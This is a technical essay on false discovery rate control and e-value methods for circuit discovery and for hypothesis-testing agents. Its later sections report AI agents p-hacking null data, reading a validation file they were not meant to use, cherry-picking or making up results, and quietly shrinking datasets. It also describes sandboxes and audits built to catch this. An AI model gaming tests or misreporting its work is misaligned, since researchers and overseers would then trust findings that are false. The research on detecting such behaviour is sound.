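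The guarantee holds if, given the inputs for a round, the results are independent of everything seen in earlier rounds. A search can ensure this by drawing a new prompt pair for each round and patching all the edges still under test on that pair. Edges may drop out at different times, and their results within a round may depend on each other in any way. Wang and colleagues allow the researcher to look at the next input before deciding whether to stop. A circuit search cannot allow this, because its null hypothesis concerns an average over prompts and the results are random because of the choice of prompt.

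If the condition fails, the FDR can exceed its target by a factor of up to c(K), as with Benjamini–Hochberg. A remedy is to replace the capital with √M − 1, where M is the highest value the capital has reached so far. This is an e-value no matter what information the researcher used to decide when to stop.

Even when the condition holds, a researcher can lose some discoveries by gathering more data. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) describes the problem for two hypotheses. With a 5% target, e-BH reports one edge if its e-value is at least 40, or both if both e-values are at least 20. Suppose the e-values are 30 and 10, then 10 and 30 after another batch. The procedure reports nothing at either point. If the search had stopped testing the first edge when its e-value reached 30, it could now report both.

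Using each edge's highest capital after the fact can push the FDR above its target, although Ville's inequality allows this for a single edge. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a case where the FDR rose to about 1.08 times its target. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, it stayed below the target, so the problem may be small in practice. Replacing the highest capital, M, with √M − 1 restores the guarantee but requires more data. The edge with a constant effect of 0.3 would need 53 pairs instead of 27, because its capital would have to reach 6,400. Each edge may have its own stopping rule, so deciding in advance to stop testing an edge when its capital reaches a certain level also keeps the guarantee, and it takes fewer pairs.

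### Edges tested one after another

ACDC decides whether to keep each edge before it moves on to the next. Testing procedures for hypotheses that arrive one at a time are called *online*. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides a total error budget among the tests to control the family-wise error rate.

Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, restores part of a search's error budget after each discovery. For example, the budget might start at 0.05, fall by slightly more than 0.01 after each unsuccessful test at the 1% level, and rise by up to 0.05 after each discovery. Four unsuccessful tests would use up most of the initial budget, so the order of the edges matters a great deal. A search that starts with a long run of unimportant edges will have little left for the important ones. The method controls a slightly different rate, the expected number of false discoveries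 divided by the expected number of discoveries.

Xu and Wang (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments*, distinguish the problem these methods address from that of collecting more data on a fixed set of hypotheses. For the second problem, they use past experiments to estimate the probability that each null hypothesis is true. They then reject as many null hypotheses as possible while keeping the average of these probabilities below the target. If the probabilities for three edges were 1%, 4% and 20%, all three null hypotheses would be rejected at a 10% target, because the average is 8.3%. To use this method, circuit researchers would first need a reliable estimate of how many edges matter and how strong they are.

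*Online e-BH* gives each hypothesis a weight in advance, and the weights must sum to at most 1. With ten equal weights, it applies the ordinary e-BH thresholds to the edges tested so far. Suppose the target is 10% and the first three e-values are 40, 60 and 150. After one edge, the search needs an e-value of at least 100 to report it. After two, it needs both e-values to be at least 50 to report the pair. After three, the threshold is 33.3, so the search can report all three edges. Later evidence can therefore lead the search to report an edge it initially passed over.

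Online methods let earlier results determine the next hypothesis, provided each new test is valid given everything seen so far. ACDC could meet this condition by using new prompts for every edge, but it would also have to run the current circuit on those prompts, which would at least double the number of runs. The error rate would then apply to claims that an edge mattered *in the graph that remained when the search tested it*.

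An edge's effect in that graph can differ from its effect in the full model, as the earlier example of interchangeable edges showed. An edge that the search kept early may also stop mattering after later removals. Its old e-value does not help settle this, because it measures evidence about the graph before those removals.

ACDC removes an edge whenever it finds too little evidence for it, and a limit on false discoveries does not limit how many of those removals are mistakes. A search with low statistical power could remove many important edges and then test the rest in a badly damaged network.

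A simpler method would be to let ACDC finish, then test the edges of the final circuit on new prompts with e-BH. The null hypotheses would no longer change, and K would be the number of edges in the circuit. For the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit and a 5% target, each edge would need an e-value of only 20 if all 68 reached it. The test would show which of the reported edges matter, but it would not recover those that ACDC had removed.

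### DISCO: when the number of hypotheses depends on the results

Some searches generate their hypotheses as they run instead of starting from a list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents at Google DeepMind that look for patterns in another model's behaviour. An agent might propose, for example, that an image model draws orange cats unusually often when the prompt mentions a kitchen. The number of hypotheses it tests depends on what it finds.

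The proof of e-BH assumes that K, the number of hypotheses, is fixed, so it doesn't hold when an agent chooses K based on its results. Suppose every null hypothesis is true and the target is 10%. An agent tests one hypothesis and stops if the e-value is at least 10, which can happen 10% of the time. Otherwise it tests 99 more, and a single discovery among the 100 hypotheses then needs an e-value of at least 1,000. Each stage alone keeps the chance of a false discovery within 10%, but the overall chance can reach about 18%.

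The agent could instead fix a maximum number of hypotheses in advance and use that as K. But if the maximum is 30 and the agent tests only 10, every threshold is three times higher than necessary. DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) lets the agent use the number it actually tests.

1. Choose a hypothesis, either a new one or one already under test.
2. Send the target model a batch of new queries and calculate a p-value.
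3. Convert the p-value into an e-value and multiply it by the hypothesis's earlier ones.
4. Freeze the hypothesis if the product reaches a set level, or after a set number of batches. The main experiments used 50 and three.
5. When the query budget runs out, apply e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

The part of the agent that chooses hypotheses receives only which of a few ranges, or bins, each e-value falls in, not the exact e-value or the target model's answers. Two e-values in the same bin therefore lead to the same decisions. Given a hypothesis's history of bins, its exact e-value is independent of K, the number of hypotheses the agent will test, so the proof can treat K as fixed.

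The method also assumes that the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis is known, and that the target model's answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. With two bins, above and below the freezing level, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α · E_A + K_max · P_H.

P_H is the probability that a true null hypothesis ever reaches the freezing level. E_A is the largest average e-value, after any number of batches, among true null hypotheses that have not reached that level. K_max is the most hypotheses the agent could test. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 5%, the freezing level is 200, E_A is about 1, P_H is 0.00006 and K_max is 30, and the bound is 5.2%. With a freezing level of 50 and more aggressive bets, the bound rises to 12%, so the researcher would have to run e-BH at a stricter level to compensate.

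A second version of the guarantee holds the FDR at α provided that no true null hypothesis reaches the freezing level in a given run. Madras and colleagues used this version in their experiments with real models, where the chance that any true null would reach that level was about 3% on average. Their target was 10%, so the unconditional bound is closer to 13%.

### How DISCO performed

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rate by testing each reported behaviour again with 100 new queries and applying the *Storey estimator*. If a behaviour is not real, its new p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the false discoveries should have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false discoveries. If 3 of 20 reported behaviours have p-values above 0.5,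 the estimate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. They also calculated the share of behaviours with p-values above 0.05, which counts a real but weak behaviour as false if it fails to replicate. The two estimates mostly agreed on average.

The experiments covered five tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Language-model methods without statistical tests had FDRs of roughly 40% to 95%. These methods included asking the target model about its own behaviour and using an agent that kept a research log. Madras and colleagues then split each method's query budget equally between finding hypotheses and testing them with e-BH. This brought the FDR down to around the 10% target on average but reduced true discoveries by 36%.

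The table gives averages per run. "Confirmed" means the replication had a p-value of at most 0.05. The FDR is the Storey estimate.

| Method | Confirmed, text tasks | FDR, text | Confirmed, image tasks | FDR, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with research log | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| The same agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Sequential e-BH with a fixed maximum K | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
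| Stopping each hypothesis at 1/α | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |

DISCO made about 60–70% more confirmed discoveries than the method with a fixed maximum. Hiding the answers from the agent did not seem to hurt its results. Half of DISCO's runs used a variant in which the agent can see everything, but the guarantee is weaker. On the text tasks, this variant confirmed 5.3 behaviours per run, versus 8.9 for the version with bins.

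Simply accepting a hypothesis when its e-value reaches 1/α also did well here, but it failed to keep the FDR below α in simulations where real behaviours were rare. This rule limits the error rate of each hypothesis separately, so its FDR depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. It may work well enough for agents that propose plausible hypotheses. It would probably fail in a search over every edge in a network, because most edges are likely to be unimportant, as in the invented search with 1,000 edges.

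### Using DISCO's ideas for edges

DISCO has not been applied to circuits, and a search over all the edges of a network would not need its main innovation, because K is known from the start. In GPT-2 small, K is 32,491. A search that tests only some of these edges, perhaps by working back from the output, can keep K at 32,491 and give the untested edges an e-value of zero. DISCO would be more useful for an agent that makes up its own hypotheses, for example about paths or groups of heads, because there is no short list of these.

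Such an agent would have to use prompts differently than circuit searches usually do. DISCO draws new queries for each hypothesis. If an agent instead tested many paths on the same prompts, the results for one path would carry information about the exact e-value of another, even after taking its bins into account, and the proof would fail. Ordinary e-BH allows shared prompts, so an agent that shares them to save computation might do better to accept a fixed maximum.

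The freezing level would also have to be higher. With the P_H of 0.00006 from the earlier example, 30,000 possible hypotheses would make the second term of the bound 1.8, which is useless because the rate cannot exceed 1. P_H is at most 1 divided by the freezing level, so a level of 3 million would reduce the term to at most 0.01. A path with a constant effect of 0.3 would still reach that level after only 45 pairs with the bets used earlier.

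The replication test is easier to transfer. A researcher could patch every reported edge on new prompts and count how many p-values exceed 0.5. With a tolerance, however, the Storey estimate will usually be too high, because an edge whose effect is below the tolerance has more than an even chance of a p-value above 0.5. With our usual tolerance of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.2, an edge with no effect would have a p-value above 0.5 in 84% of tests on 100 new pairs and in almost all tests on 1,000. If all the false edges had no effect, a circuit in which 10% of the edges are false discoveries would get an estimate of about 17% with 100 pairs and 20% with 1,000.

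## What if the search also changes its prompts, measures or hypotheses?

An e-process lets a researcher stop for any reason, but it tests only one null hypothesis. For an edge, that hypothesis specifies a model, a population of prompts, a corruption method, an output measure and a tolerance. The researcher may change the size of the next bet, because nobody has seen the next prompt pair yet. But if the researcher changes the measure and recalculates the effects on pairs already patched, the results influence which bet those pairs receive, so the bet may no longer be fair.

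A new corruption method causes the same problem, even though it requires new runs of the model, because the clean prompts haven't changed. If the sample happens to contain many sentences in which an edge has an unusually large effect, the edge will tend to look strong under both name swaps and random noise.

The tolerance is a partial exception because a confidence sequence covers every possible average at once. If its lower limit is 0.06, the researcher can claim an effect above 0.05 even if they picked 0.05 afterwards. They still shouldn't present 0.05 as a tolerance they set in advance.

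### One edge, four measures

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher patches an edge on 200 prompt pairs and calculates four measures from the same runs. Each measure has its own tolerance and betting test.

| Measure | E-value |
|---|---|
| Average drop in the right name's probability | 1.8 |
| Average absolute change in that probability | 4.2 |
| Average KL divergence from the unpatched predictions | 24 |
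| Share of pairs where the logit difference drops by more than the tolerance | 0.4 |

The researcher reports only the KL divergence, with an e-value of 24 and an error rate of 5%. Each test has an error rate of at most 5%, but the chance that at least one of the four e-values reaches 20 by mistake can be as high as 20%. For four ordinary tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 18.5% if the results are independent and about 14% if each pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5.

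The largest of four e-values can have an expected value of up to 4, so the researcher should divide it by four, which leaves 6. The average of all four is also a valid e-value, and here it is 7.6. However, a large average would only show that the edge matters under at least one measure. To claim that it matters under the KL divergence, the researcher can apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold from 20 to 80.

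This correction requires few extra pairs if the researcher lists the measures in advance. With the bets used earlier, an edge with a constant effect of 0.3 takes 14 pairs to reach 80, compared with nine to reach 20. The researcher can also favour one measure, for example by requiring 40 for the KL divergence and 120 for each of the others. But a reader who sees only the 24 can't tell that there were three other measures.

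### Declaring the choices beforehand

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that preregistration gives little protection when the data come from a language model. The model is always available, so a researcher can run the study privately, adjust it until it works and then preregister the successful version.

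One proposal is to register the study and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. A test of this proposal used tasks with no real effect, such as finding AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and tried 11 ways of prompting on 20 models. When a prompt produced a false effect in one model, it failed to do so in the next about 73% of the time. In a preregistered follow-up, six of seven false effects disappeared.

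A circuit claim is about one model, and a later model can't confirm it because components such as head 9.9 of GPT-2 small have no exact counterpart elsewhere. But the researcher could publish the edges, measure, corruption method and code, then generate the test prompts from a random seed that didn't exist at publication, such as the following week's lottery numbers. Private experiments on other prompts wouldn't bias this test, because the researcher couldn't have known which prompts it would use.

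The drawback is that the researcher can't respond to surprises. If the registered measure turns out to be bad, they can explore alternatives on the same prompts but need new prompts to test what they find.

### Splitting the prompts or drawing new ones

A researcher with a fixed set of prompts can search on one part and save the rest for confirmation. Suppose there are 100 pairs and an edge has a true effect of 0.07, with the usual tolerance of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.2. A single 5% test detects this edge 80% of the time with all 100 pairs, but only 55% of the time with 50.

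Splitting also helps because the second test has to correct only for the edges that the search selected. If the search selects 100 edges, a Bonferroni correction requires an e-value of 2,000 instead of about 640,000. An edge with a constant effect of 0.3 then needs 23 pairs instead of 40 to reach the required e-value.

The confirmation prompts can be used for only one test. If the edge fails that test and the researcher revises the hypothesis in response, those prompts have become part of the search.

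In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) measured how much damage reuse can do in a search for improvements to a model. To pass, a change must improve performance by more than a set margin in each of two environments. Guo simulated 64 candidate changes whose improvement in one environment exactly equaled the margin, so none should have passed.

| How the search chose and tested a candidate | False passes |
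|---|---|
| Chose it using separate data | 0.052% |
| Chose the best-looking one on the test data and counted the same data as evidence | 3.802% |
| Chose it in the same way, then tested it on new data | 0.063% |

Reusing data increased false passes 73-fold, and using new data almost completely removed the increase. Even the highest false-pass rate was below the 5% that the threshold of 20 allows, but only because this test was very conservative and its rate without reuse was far below 5%.

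A search that tests each hypothesis on new data still needs to correct for the number of hypotheses it tests. In another of Guo's simulations, a search that applied a valid test to 500 candidates without this correction accepted at least one bad candidate in 99.9% of runs.

Circuit researchers can often get new prompts with almost no effort. The MIB benchmark's templates can produce billions of indirect-object sentences, so a search could use a new batch for every hypothesis and need compute only for the patching.

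But testing on new sentences from the same 43 templates only helps rule out a result that depends on chance features of the old sentences. The result could still depend on features of the templates, so to claim that it holds for other phrasings, the researcher would have to hold back whole templates from the search.

Suppose a researcher searches on 30 templates, saves 13, and places one bet on each saved template. For an edge with a constant effect of 0.3, the capital would reach 79 after all 13 bets. That is enough to correct for three measures, but just short of the 80 needed for four.

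### Using the same prompts again

When new prompts are scarce, the researcher can limit how much each test reveals about the held-back data. The *reusable holdout*, published by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2015, does this by adding noise. The researcher calculates an effect on the search prompts, and a program compares it with the effect on the held-back prompts. If the two agree within a slightly randomised margin, the program returns the search value, which reveals almost nothing new. If they disagree, it returns the held-back value with random noise added and counts the query towards a limit.

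Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.09 on the search prompts. If its average on the held-back prompts is 0.085, the researcher sees 0.09 again. If it is 0.02, they see about 0.024 and learn that the edge was probably a chance finding.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) write in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that methods of this kind need immense datasets before their guarantees become useful. They study updates to medical software, where test data are hard to get, and use an extreme version in which the developer learns only whether each update passed.

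These one-bit answers let us count every hypothesis the developer could have tested. The first hypothesis is fixed, the second depends on one answer, the third on two, and so on. Ten successive tests therefore come from a tree of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction for the whole tree lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00005. Feng and colleagues recover some power by passing on part of the error allowance after each success and by accounting for how similar the updates are.

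We can compare this with drawing new prompts for each of ten hypotheses. The figures are based on a true effect of 0.07 for each hypothesis, 80% power for each test, and simple Bonferroni corrections.

| | New prompts each time | The same prompts, pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|
| P-value threshold | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Prompt pairs per test | about 190 | about 360 |
| Different prompt pairs in total | about 1,900 | about 360 |
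| Pairs to patch in total | about 1,900 | about 3,600 |

Reuse requires only a fifth as many prompts but nearly twice as much patching. This is worthwhile when people write the prompts by hand, but not when templates generate them. Generating prompts from templates takes almost no effort, and patching takes most of the compute.

### When an agent runs the analysis

A language-model agent can make dozens of analytic choices in the time a person takes to make one. In the social-science study *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code fitted about 55 statistical models per run by default, and Codex about 18.

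*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Some corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this didn't restore the intended error rate, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

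Gunsilius and colleagues take advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun it on random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If p is the original p-value, the corrected one is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b),

where a is how often the agent chooses that analysis on subsamples where its p-value is at most p, and b is how often it does so on the others. Suppose p is 0.03, a is 60% and b is 20%. The corrected p-value is then about 0.085. If a and b are equal, the agent's choice didn't depend on how good the result looked, and the p-value stays at 0.03.

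This could suit circuit searches, since a prompt generator can supply new datasets instead of subsamples. But the method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. An agent with 32,491 edges to choose from may never pick the one it reported again. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and that no person changed the instructions after seeing results.

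### Agents that explain circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 example prompts, and asked it what each component does. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component, so for each one it may have considered around 14 to 22 hypotheses before settling on one.

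The agent also wrote its own prompts. To check whether a head in the indirect-object circuit responds only to sentences about giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". This is sensible because it tests the hypothesis beyond the original template. But an effect on a few sentences that the agent wrote doesn't estimate an average over any defined population, so it has no error rate.

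The researchers compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six circuit tasks and found them fairly close. Overall, the agent did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and had to answer immediately. The comparison covers only the final explanations, so it doesn't account for the quality of the agent's experiments or the number of hypotheses that failed along the way.

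The published explanations were also imperfect evidence. One head in the model Pythia-160M supposedly attends to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude could also list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory when asked directly. But it wasn't relying on memory alone, because scrambling the experimental results made its explanations much worse once the noise was strong enough.

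Memorisation doesn't invalidate a test on new prompts, because a researcher may take a hypothesis from anywhere. But it makes it hard to judge an agent's search by whether it finds a famous circuit.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 84 small circuits built from known programs, with 163 components in total. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. HyVE stops at the first hypothesis that the evidence seems to support. After three failures, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

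On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger language models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but testing was the weak step. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time but designed weaker tests.

Khan and colleagues also let Claude Code work without HyVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network in 15 of 31 tasks. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed from the examples without loading the model. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, so a reader couldn't tell from a correct answer whether the agent had tested that answer.

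HyVE stops at the first supported hypothesis, which would raise the error rate even if the tests were good. If each false hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing, three independent attempts would give a 14% chance that one did. The real rate is unknown, because a language model decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.

### POPPER: several tests of one claim

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that combines an agent's successive experiments more formally. POPPER starts with a broad claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". One agent proposes a narrower consequence that data can test, and a second agent runs the test and calculates a p-value. Like DISCO, POPPER turns the p-values into e-values and multiplies them. With a 10% error rate, the claim passes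 when the product reaches 10.

For ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the capital to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third failed to run, and the fourth gave 0.00047 and raised the capital to 30.78. That final value is correct only if the failed test also halved the capital, as a p-value of 1 would. Treating failures this way is a safe choice, because an agent then gains nothing by letting an unpromising test crash.

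The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. If the broad null hypothesis is true, so is the null hypothesis of every narrower test.
2. Each e-value is valid given everything the agents have already seen. POPPER's design agent therefore sees descriptions of the datasets and earlier p-values, but not the data themselves.
3. The decision to stop depends only on data already used.

A language model checks the first assumption by judging whether each proposed test is relevant. Huang and colleagues measured false positives, with a target rate of 10%, by shuffling the columns of real datasets to destroy the relationships between them. The interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma tests concern which genes regulate those two immune-system proteins, and DiscoveryBench covers claims from several fields.

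| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values, instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23.0% | 78.0% | not listed |

The full system stayed close to its target and confirmed about 60% of the true claims. But the first, second and fourth rows use the same e-value arithmetic, and their error rates range from 8% to 78%. The guarantee depends on how well the agent chooses its tests and calculates its p-values. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes than these old ones, but the mathematics doesn't ensure it.

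Shuffling may also make the problem look smaller than it is. In real data, an irrelevant test can detect a relationship that exists but has nothing to do with the claim. Shuffling removes most of these relationships.

Nobody seems to have applied POPPER to circuits, but the relevance assumption would matter there too. Suppose the broad null hypothesis is that an attention head has no important effect on the task under any of four measures. An agent could patch the head on one batch of prompts and measure the change in probability, then use a new batch to measure the KL divergence. It could multiply the e-values from the two tests, because the broad null hypothesis implies the null hypothesis of each test. The agent can therefore change measures during a search, as long as it uses new prompts each time and claims only that the head has an important effect under at least one of the measures.

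A test of whether the head attends to the right name would not qualify. A head can attend to a name and still have no effect on the output, so rejecting "it doesn't attend to the name" gives no evidence against the broad null hypothesis. Claude Code often relied on this kind of observational evidence in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

### Can software keep the accounts?

POPPER relies on the agent to submit every test. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, tries to enforce this by giving the agent an official result only when it calls a function that also updates the error budget. The budget follows LORD, a relative of alpha-investing that raises the p-value threshold soon after a discovery. In one demonstration, the threshold rose from 0.0007 before a discovery to 0.002 just after it.

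Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. Testing each at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced that rate to 1.1% but also reduced power from 64% to 29%.

Correctly accounting for the tests doesn't help if the p-values are wrong. In a case study with five hypotheses about improving a classifier, a common but invalid test gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave those three hypotheses p-values from 0.125 to 1. Sargsyan's system therefore runs the statistical test itself and assigns each hypothesis its own part of the validation data in advance. With 20 hypotheses, each gets only about a twentieth of the data.

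The agent could still open the validation file without permission. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs that maximised validation accuracy, told it where the file was and encouraged it to use any data it could find. Every working program read the file, but none could when run in a sandbox that didn't contain it. When Claude was given ordinary instructions, none of its programs tried to read the file. Sargsyan has only tested the sandbox separately, and the main system doesn't use it yet.

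Evidence is mixed on whether agents hide experiments without such encouragement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the complete logs of two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that some agents picked favourable results from incompatible settings or made results up, and its automatic inspector may have missed other cases. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that an agent that runs short of computing power may use a smaller dataset without mentioning it.

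Several groups now use software to audit an agent's work afterwards. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a team that runs online product experiments and found its agent recommending tricks such as dropping days with bad results. The team now checks completed sessions for searches across measures and for experiments extended after someone saw the results. Such audits need good records. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents judged claims less accurately when they worked from the records of two other systems, which lacked DiscoveryAgent's detailed history of each result.

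An agent with access to the model and the templates can always run tests it doesn't record, and no sandbox can prevent this without also preventing the search. But unrecorded tests matter only if they can affect the official result. Suppose a separate program draws new prompts after the agent submits its hypothesis, runs the patching itself and counts every submission. Then the agent's chance of getting a false edge through the official test is at most the stated rate, even if it privately tried a thousand edges first.

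The count has to cover every run of the agent. If a researcher starts ten copies, each with its own 5% error budget, and publishes only the one that succeeds, the chance of a false result can reach 40%. Each run's records will still look correct, because the researcher doesn't need to hide anything inside a run.

Even a complete count doesn't show whether the hypothesis was worth testing. Sargsyan notes that an agent could compare its improvement with a deliberately weak baseline. The equivalent for a circuit is a corruption that disrupts much more than the information in question, so that almost any edge has a large effect. Such an edge would pass a valid test on new prompts, and the statistical claim would be true, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the edge carries information about names.

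## How could a pipeline show that its stated error rate is right?

The e-BH procedure provably keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below its target if every e-value is valid, but the proof does not show that a particular program computes valid e-values. A script that works through the templates in order, uses the same prompts twice or clips a measure in the wrong direction will break the guarantee without any warning. In the POPPER experiments, versions with the same e-value arithmetic had error rates between 8% and 78%.

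The alternative is to measure the error rate with a *calibration check*. The researcher runs the whole pipeline many times on cases with a known answer, records the share of false edges each time and compares the average with the stated rate. This catches mistakes that a proof rules out by assumption, but the result applies only to networks and prompts like those in the check.

No published circuit search seems to have reported such a check, mainly because the searches don't state an FDR. But the test cases needed for the check exist.

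### Networks with known circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head then averages the marks. The network also contains an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

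We therefore know what every component does, including which ones do nothing. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing these dimensions, which sometimes changed the computation. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but it stored each token's target position in a different form from the original, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

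In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used the compiled networks as templates for training new ones. During training, they replaced a component's value in the new network with its value on another input, made the same replacement in the compiled network, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced values in components that were meant to be idle, and penalised the new network if its answer became wrong. Without this second penalty, these components often took part in the computation.

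The weights of the resulting networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. The benchmark has 86 networks, but each is tiny and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues regard it as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. This claim is probably too strong for gradient-based methods, because Gupta and colleagues also found that the gradients in these networks were unusually small. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar, which seems fair for both benchmarks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions concerns that results on synthetic networks may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

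The known answers also have limits. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping in values from another input, some components outside the circuit affected the output. The training acts on whole components, so it doesn't directly ensure that an unused edge between two circuit components has no effect.

### Inert edges are too easy

An idle component in a compiled network has no effect on any prompt, so exact patching gives zero every time. Its edges can never pass a test against a positive tolerance, even if the researcher tests them after every batch and stops at the first success. A pipeline with a badly flawed stopping rule could therefore produce no false discoveries on these edges.

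Such edges still help find other mistakes, such as misleading attribution scores or code that patches the wrong position. But testing the stopping rule requires edges whose effects are close to the tolerance and vary realistically between prompts.

A researcher could make test cases with known false edges from a real model. Suppose they patch 500 edges of GPT-2 small on all 10,000 prompt pairs in one split of the MIB benchmark, which takes 5 million runs, and store every effect. If they treat these pairs as the whole population, they know each edge's average effect exactly. They can then take an edge with an average of 0.03 and multiply all its stored effects by two thirds. This lowers its average to 0.02, which makes it a false edge exactly at the boundary when the tolerance is 0.02. Its effects still rise and fall with those of other edges.

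The pipeline can then draw random pairs from this table instead of patching the model. It could simulate a thousand searches, including all their repeated looks at the data, without running GPT-2 again. This would test the statistics but not the patching code.

### Testing the reported edges again

A researcher can check the reported circuit in the model itself by using fresh prompts. Patching each of 68 reported edges on 10,000 new prompt pairs takes 680,000 runs. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, its average has a standard error of 0.002, which is small enough to tell whether almost every edge is above or below the tolerance. With fewer pairs, the researcher would need a correction such as the Storey estimator.

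One circuit gives only one share of false edges, but the FDR is the average of that share over many searches. Retesting the reported edges also can't show which edges the search missed. If the corruption method disrupts more than intended, it will do so on the new prompts too.

The *MIB* leaderboard offers a kind of independent confirmation. Researchers upload their circuits, and the organisers evaluate them on private prompts with names and objects that don't appear in the public test set. However, they evaluate each circuit's faithfulness, not its individual edges. Elsewhere, the search itself often uses the held-out prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes the usual practice as choosing the smallest circuit that reaches a target, generally at least 80%, on the held-out test set.

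| Check | What we know | Similarity to a large trained model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network | The job of every component | Low | Errors near the tolerance |
| InterpBench network | Which components the task needs | Similar weights, but tiny and with one task | Behaviour of models with many tasks |
| Stored effects | Every tested edge's average over the pool | Effects come from the real model | Patching mistakes, other prompts |
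| Fresh prompts | A close estimate for each reported edge | It is the model in question | Missed edges, a misleading corruption |

### What the latest benchmarks show

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) compares search methods on 16 small networks with known circuits. It reports the AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit. It also reports *precision*, the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit, and *recall*, the share of the circuit's edges that the search finds. For precision and recall, the search may select no more edges than the true circuit contains. The figures are medians.

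| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.98 | 71% | 56% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.96 | 60% | 59% |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.98 | 58% | 58% |

Typically, 30–40% of the selected edges are false, even though the AUROC looks excellent. This can happen because few edges belong to the circuit, about 6% in the median case. In a network with 15 circuit edges and 247 others, if the AUROC is 0.95, on average about 12 false edges rank above a circuit edge. The AUROC also summarises performance over all thresholds, whereas a stated error rate applies only to the threshold the researcher chose.

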